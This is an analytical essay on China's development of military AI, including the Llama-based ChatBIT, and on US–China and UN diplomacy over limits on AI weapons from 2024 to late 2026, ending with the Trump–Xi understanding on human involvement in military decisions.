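The main example comes from the academy where He Lei had been vice-president. Researchers there built a chatbot called ChatBIT for military dialogue and intelligence work with public sources. They adapted it from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, a language model that the American company Meta had released for others to download and modify, and described it in a Chinese journal in March 2024. Meta's licence forbids military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this once people had downloaded the model.

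The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot also built on Llama. ChatBIT scored higher on two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE. It correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, which Vicuna got wrong, and gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese method for rating weapons. These results are modest, because a model trained on military material should beat a general one on military questions, and because BLEU and ROUGE mainly count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, which is a better test of vocabulary than of judgment. The academy's researchers argued that ChatBIT was ready for use in answering military questions, analysing situations and supporting operations, but Cheung gives no example of a unit using it.

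Two of Cheung's other cases relate more directly to combat. Engineers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose the settings for jamming enemy radar and a second program to adjust the jamming from moment to moment. In one simulation, this raised the system's score by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO studied using language models to direct simulated troops in training exercises. Cheung also finds PLA experts asking for AI that plans missions autonomously, merges satellite data with intercepted communications and runs influence campaigns.

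All this is good evidence that China is arming with AI, but it does not show that China has no interest in limits, because a state can want both. He Lei opposed nuclear proliferation and defended China's arsenal in the same answer, and the United States promotes its Political Declaration while it builds military AI. If building such systems proved that a government did not care about their risks, both He Lei's call and the Declaration would be insincere.

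A PLA writer had already explained why a country might do both. In an opinion piece in PLA Daily (2020), the armed forces' newspaper, the writer compared military AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The systems are not yet robust or predictable, but they could provide a strategic advantage, and no great power dares to fall behind. The table shows a simple version for two countries, where 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

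| | United States accepts limits | United States keeps arming |
|---|---|---|
| China accepts limits | China 3, US 3 | China 1, US 4 |
| China keeps arming | China 4, US 1 | China 2, US 2 |

China does better by arming whatever the United States does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the United States holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the United States arms. The United States faces the same payoffs, so both arm and each gets 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if limits held. A government in this position would build ChatBIT and also sincerely ask the UN for rules.

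But an insincere Chinese government would also arm while calling for limits, hoping to reach the bottom-left square, where its rival is bound and it is not. ChatBIT and He Lei's call are therefore weak evidence either way. A willingness to accept inspection would be better evidence, because inspection stops a country from signing and then cheating. China's published proposals up to 2024 did not offer to accept inspection.

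Cheung could have made a stronger case by citing China's diplomatic record, which bears directly on whether Beijing wants limits. China had declined a mild, non-binding text in Seoul three days before the Sina report, and its proposed ban on autonomous weapons would cover almost nothing. His article discusses neither fact and focuses mainly on Meta's inability to control who uses its models. Cheung also treats a retired general as speaking for Beijing without explaining why. ChatBIT is weak evidence about He Lei personally, since he left the academy six years before the academy's researchers published the work.

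### Doubts about AI inside the PLA

Military AI could hurt the PLA itself, which is a stronger reason to think that some Chinese officers want limits. The writer in PLA Daily warned that many AI systems operating on one battlefield can interfere with one another and cause accidents. The writer also expected an enemy to try to break into them and noted that algorithms that learn from large amounts of data are vulnerable if that data is poisoned.

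Speed creates a further problem. The writer imagined a fully automated war in which AI picks out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plans precise strikes within moments. The other side then has almost no time to decide, so each side has a reason to strike first. Better engineering would make the AI more reliable but could worsen this problem by leaving the enemy even less time. This is the article's best argument for international rules, because a country cannot solve the problem by testing its own systems.

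One opinion piece from 2020 cannot show what the PLA as a whole believes, and other Chinese officers saw AI mainly as a chance to catch up. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), focuses on obstacles to the PLA's use of AI, but it also describes a government and strategic community confident that AI could help China match or surpass American military power. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called the shift to AI-centred warfare a "rare opportunity". An officer who believes this has a reason to resist any limit that takes effect before China has caught up, though he might welcome one that mostly restrained the United States.

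Newer research also treats the PLA's adoption of AI as both ambitious and difficult. RAND (2026), the American research organisation, assessed the direction, scope and challenges of the PLA's AI programme. It examined public statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA links. These sources are a far better basis for judging Chinese military thinking than a single remark by a retired officer. In a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) examines Chinese interest in AI for nuclear command and military decision-making, the risks of joining AI to nuclear forces, and the PLA's difficulties in adopting AI.

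An army that distrusts its software may test it more or wait for a better version, so difficulty in adopting AI is not evidence of restraint. PLA writers do have a reason to keep people in charge however good the software is. A Chinese text from 2025, cited in a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American site on military affairs, argues that AI cannot settle who holds command because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This view fits both China's diplomatic language about human control and ChatBIT, which advises people and leaves the decision to them. An officer could therefore hold this view and still want as much military AI as possible.

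The safeguard also depends on how capable the commanders are. War on the Rocks reports that on 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, and Zhang Youxia, whose meeting with Sullivan had drawn praise from He Lei. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Commanders without that experience may find it harder to recognise when a machine's advice is wrong.

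## Chinese proposals and US–China talks, November 2024 to December 2026

In September 2024 He Lei asked for UN restrictions on AI in war and for better contact between the Chinese and American militaries. Chinese officials returned to both subjects many times over the next two years. By December 2026 China had put forward or accepted many principles for how states in general should behave on military AI and a few promises that committed particular governments, but no rule that let outsiders check whether a government was complying.

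### Five principles for the United Nations

General Assembly resolution 79/239, which grew out of the Seoul summit, invited states to give their views on military AI. China replied in April 2025 with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which sets out five principles and some proposals for carrying them out. The second column of the table gives China's requests. The other two columns are an interpretation, because China did not explain how states should apply the principles.

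| Principle | What China asks of states | What it would take in practice | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence | Seek no absolute military advantage through AI; avoid miscalculation and an arms race | Ceilings on some systems, or at least disclosure of programmes and a way to warn a rival of accidents | No, because nobody has defined absolute advantage |
| People first | Treat humans as finally responsible; keep relevant weapons under human control | A named commander for every attack, with enough time to stop it | Only if armies released records of attacks |
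| AI for good | Obey humanitarian law; reduce collateral casualties | Legal review of new weapons and investigation of strikes that kill civilians | Partly, by investigating strikes |
| Agile governance | Assess risks early, train personnel and limit proliferation without hindering peaceful technology | Risk tiers, tests for each tier, regular updates and some export controls | Yes, if states published the tiers and test results |
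| Multilateralism | Support the UN; build frameworks on broad consensus | Negotiating at the UN and accepting the result | Yes, from votes and negotiating records |

The most concrete proposal is a system for testing military AI according to its level of risk. It could become a real rule if states agreed on the levels and the tests. But China wants each country to write its own regulations "based on their national conditions", so an army could put its own drones in the lowest risk level and approve them using its own test. The submission also drops the 2021 paper's demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. China now asks only for human control of "relevant" weapon systems, without specifying which ones. It does not call for a treaty or a ban.

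Multilateralism is the easiest of the five to check because UN votes are public. China's record on it is mixed. China abstained on the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. A year later, it either voted for resolution 79/239 or did not vote. Neither resolution restricts any weapon, and China would have given up little by voting for either.

### A Coruña and the statements of 2026

Outside the UN, China again declined to sign a summit declaration, this time at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, a much smaller share than at either earlier summit. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts but did not sign this one. That weakens one explanation for China's refusals in 2023 and 2024, that it was reluctant to join an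 American-led framework, because China refused again when the United States did not join.

Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. In the ministry's account of his remarks, he went through the five principles but did not explain the refusal. He also promised that China would not engage in an AI arms race with other countries and would keep its policy transparent. Outsiders can partly check the promise of transparency by seeing what China publishes, though a transparent policy need not reveal anything about particular weapons. The promise to avoid an arms race is much harder to check, because Li said in the same passage that China would advance "military intelligentization" and did not explain at what point that would become an arms race.

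These reasons come from Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, not from either government. Jin argues that the United States fears rules would slow its development and deployment of military AI and cost it its lead. He adds that it does not want to write standards with China, and that it prefers to keep its intentions on autonomous weapons ambiguous while presenting itself as responsible. According to Jin, China found phrases such as "responsible use" vague and objected that nothing in the declaration offset the advantage of countries that started early. He also says China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop its own systems. In his view, both countries doubted that compliance could be verified and thought the declaration too general to be of much use.

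Some of these reasons conflict. A declaration too vague to be worth signing would be unlikely to limit China's freedom to develop military AI. Jin also criticises the United States for refusing binding rules, then faults the declaration for not being binding. The point about catching up is more revealing because it applies equally to rules made at the UN. If China needs freedom to develop military AI until it catches up, an effective UN restriction would be less welcome than the declaration it refused to sign in Spain. But this is a journalist's explanation, and Li did not offer it.

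Chinese officials nevertheless continued to appeal to the UN. Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament, addressed UN exchanges on military AI on 15 June 2026. According to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called military AI an irreversible trend, so he was asking states to manage it rather than stop it. He wanted weapons under human control "at all times" and a consensus-based framework open to every country. He asked for the UN to play "an appropriate role", which, at least in English, is weaker than the "main channel" China had wanted in The Hague in 2023. Xi Jinping made similar points about AI in general in Shanghai a month later. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he called for AI to stay under human control and for recognition of the UN's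 important role, but the report mentions no military uses.

In September, a PLA Daily commentary by Xie Siqiang of the AMS, He Lei's former academy, again used the phrase "main channel". Xie warned that biased data could worsen strategic misjudgments and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. He cited a Red Cross official's call at an earlier Xiangshan Forum for binding international rules, and hoped that year's forum would help turn shared ideas into effective rules. Xie did not name any weapon or use of AI that such rules should restrict.

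The defence minister, Dong Jun, addressed delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions at the forum the next day, 16 September. According to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026), he called for more dialogue as rivalries over AI and outer space grow, and for major powers to play a bigger role in security. As reported, he appealed for better behaviour but made no specific promise about Chinese weapons.

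### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, was the best chance in years to turn such appeals into law. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposal shrank during the week. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is also the most detailed:

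- Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
- By Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing humanitarian law, with further rules "where appropriate".
- During the night this turned into an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
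- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, states considered a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m. the word "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. The objection to the second is odd because the treaty's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. He Lei had also asked the UN for "restrictions", at least in English translation.

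States have until 2028 to "elaborate" the instrument, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short. States have promised to work on a text, but they have not agreed that it will be binding, and any of the treaty's 128 parties can still block it.

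There is little evidence of China's role in the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, groups China with Iran and with European and NATO states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. The grouping is loose, because the same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. China seems to have been neither a leader nor the main obstacle, since it was not one of the seven countries that led the push for a treaty, and Løvold blames only Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

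China also gives up little by being willing to accept a protocol as long as its proposed ban covers almost nothing. How much an eventual protocol restricts will depend on how it defines an autonomous weapon, and the consensus rule lets China veto any definition broader than its own, as it helped to do in May 2023. An offer during the new talks to drop some of the five conditions it set in 2022 would be a better sign of its intentions.

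### Human control of nuclear weapons

Because the UN process is so slow, some experts look to the two leading AI powers instead. Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* reports on a lecture in Beijing by Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Geiss considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate. He suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and wished that the United States and China would take up the issue. Outsiders could check compliance with such a moratorium if the scientists chose measurable thresholds. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. His proposal relies more on the great powers than He Lei's appeal to the UN did.

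The two governments already shared one principle. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi stated at an Asia-Pacific summit that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, calls this an important political foundation for cooperation, though the article misdates the statement to December. The statement helps explain why China had refused the Seoul Blueprint two months earlier. China evidently did not object to human control of nuclear weapons itself, but it may have disliked the Blueprint's broader wording on actions that inform a nuclear decision.

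Qi, who teaches at Peking University, explains why the broader wording matters. AI affects nuclear decisions at many points in a complex system of people and machines, so keeping it out of the final launch decision is not enough. If software misread satellite data and reported an incoming attack, and a president ordered a launch in response, a machine's error would have caused the war even though a human made the decision. Qi adds that AI may help the stronger side find and strike its rival's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel that it must use its weapons or lose them, which would leave even less time to question the software's report. The 2024 statement addresses none of this, and neither country lets the other inspect its command systems, so the statement remains a principle.

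### Criticism in March, a channel in September

Despite the agreement on nuclear weapons, the Chinese military still criticised American practice in other areas. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, about American demands that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and about the use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In the ministry's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, Jiang answered that giving algorithms power over life and death would erode responsibility in war and could bring the disaster in the film *The Terminator* closer to reality. He wanted humans to stay in charge and the UN to be at the centre of AI governance.

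In his answer, he stated a principle aimed at a rival and made no new promise about the PLA. He objected to AI "excessively" affecting decisions in war, which leaves room for some influence, as in the PLA's own projects. The official English version also includes a demand that all relevant weapon systems be under human control, which is missing from the Chinese version. In 2023, the English text of Wu Qian's answer was weaker than the Chinese.

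The tone was friendlier by September. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely. The White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. It expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text gave the date as "in November 2026".

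Both steps are promises, and it is fairly easy to check at a basic level whether officials meet. Neither passage mentions armed forces. In a separate military part of the summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This is close to what He Lei had asked for in 2024, but the reported terms do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether a commander could use the new AI channel when a weapon malfunctions.

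Qi had said in June that a useful channel should have the narrow purpose of establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real or faked and whether it is spreading. It should not try to settle blame during the incident. If a software fault caused a Chinese drone to turn towards an American ship, for example, China would use Qi's template to quickly send the time of the fault, the systems affected, how confident it was about the cause, any signs of deception and the steps it was taking to contain the problem.

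The Americans might suspect a trick, and a message alone could not rule one out, but they could watch whether the drone turned back. Such a channel can therefore reduce the danger of a mistake without much trust between the two sides, but only if they have agreed beforehand on what to report. The published wording on the channel includes no reporting requirements.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

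Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, and then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

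Bessent's first version would forbid a drone from finding and destroying a single truck by itself, because that is a military decision, but his last version would not forbid it, because few people would call the strike a major operation. "Involved" is even looser than the "human control" in China's 2021 paper, since it could describe an officer who starts the operation and leaves the rest to the machine.

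No written statement released after the talks records the understanding. In the Chinese readout, which Xinhua published on the day of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. The readout presents these points as Xi's own views. The only agreement it attributes to both leaders is a plan of action for stable relations, and it does not mention the September dialogue or the incident channel.

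Bessent may still be right that the leaders agreed. China has called for human control of weapons since 2021, so Xi would have conceded nothing by repeating that position to Trump. According to Bot Mutiny, American delegates in Geneva that week also said the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, although the United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a similar split on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

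The oral understanding is weaker than the nuclear statement of 2024. It is at most a promise, and because one side has described it in three ways and the other has not described it at all, its terms are too uncertain for anyone to show that a government has broken it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump and Xi could put it in writing at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet again in mid-December.
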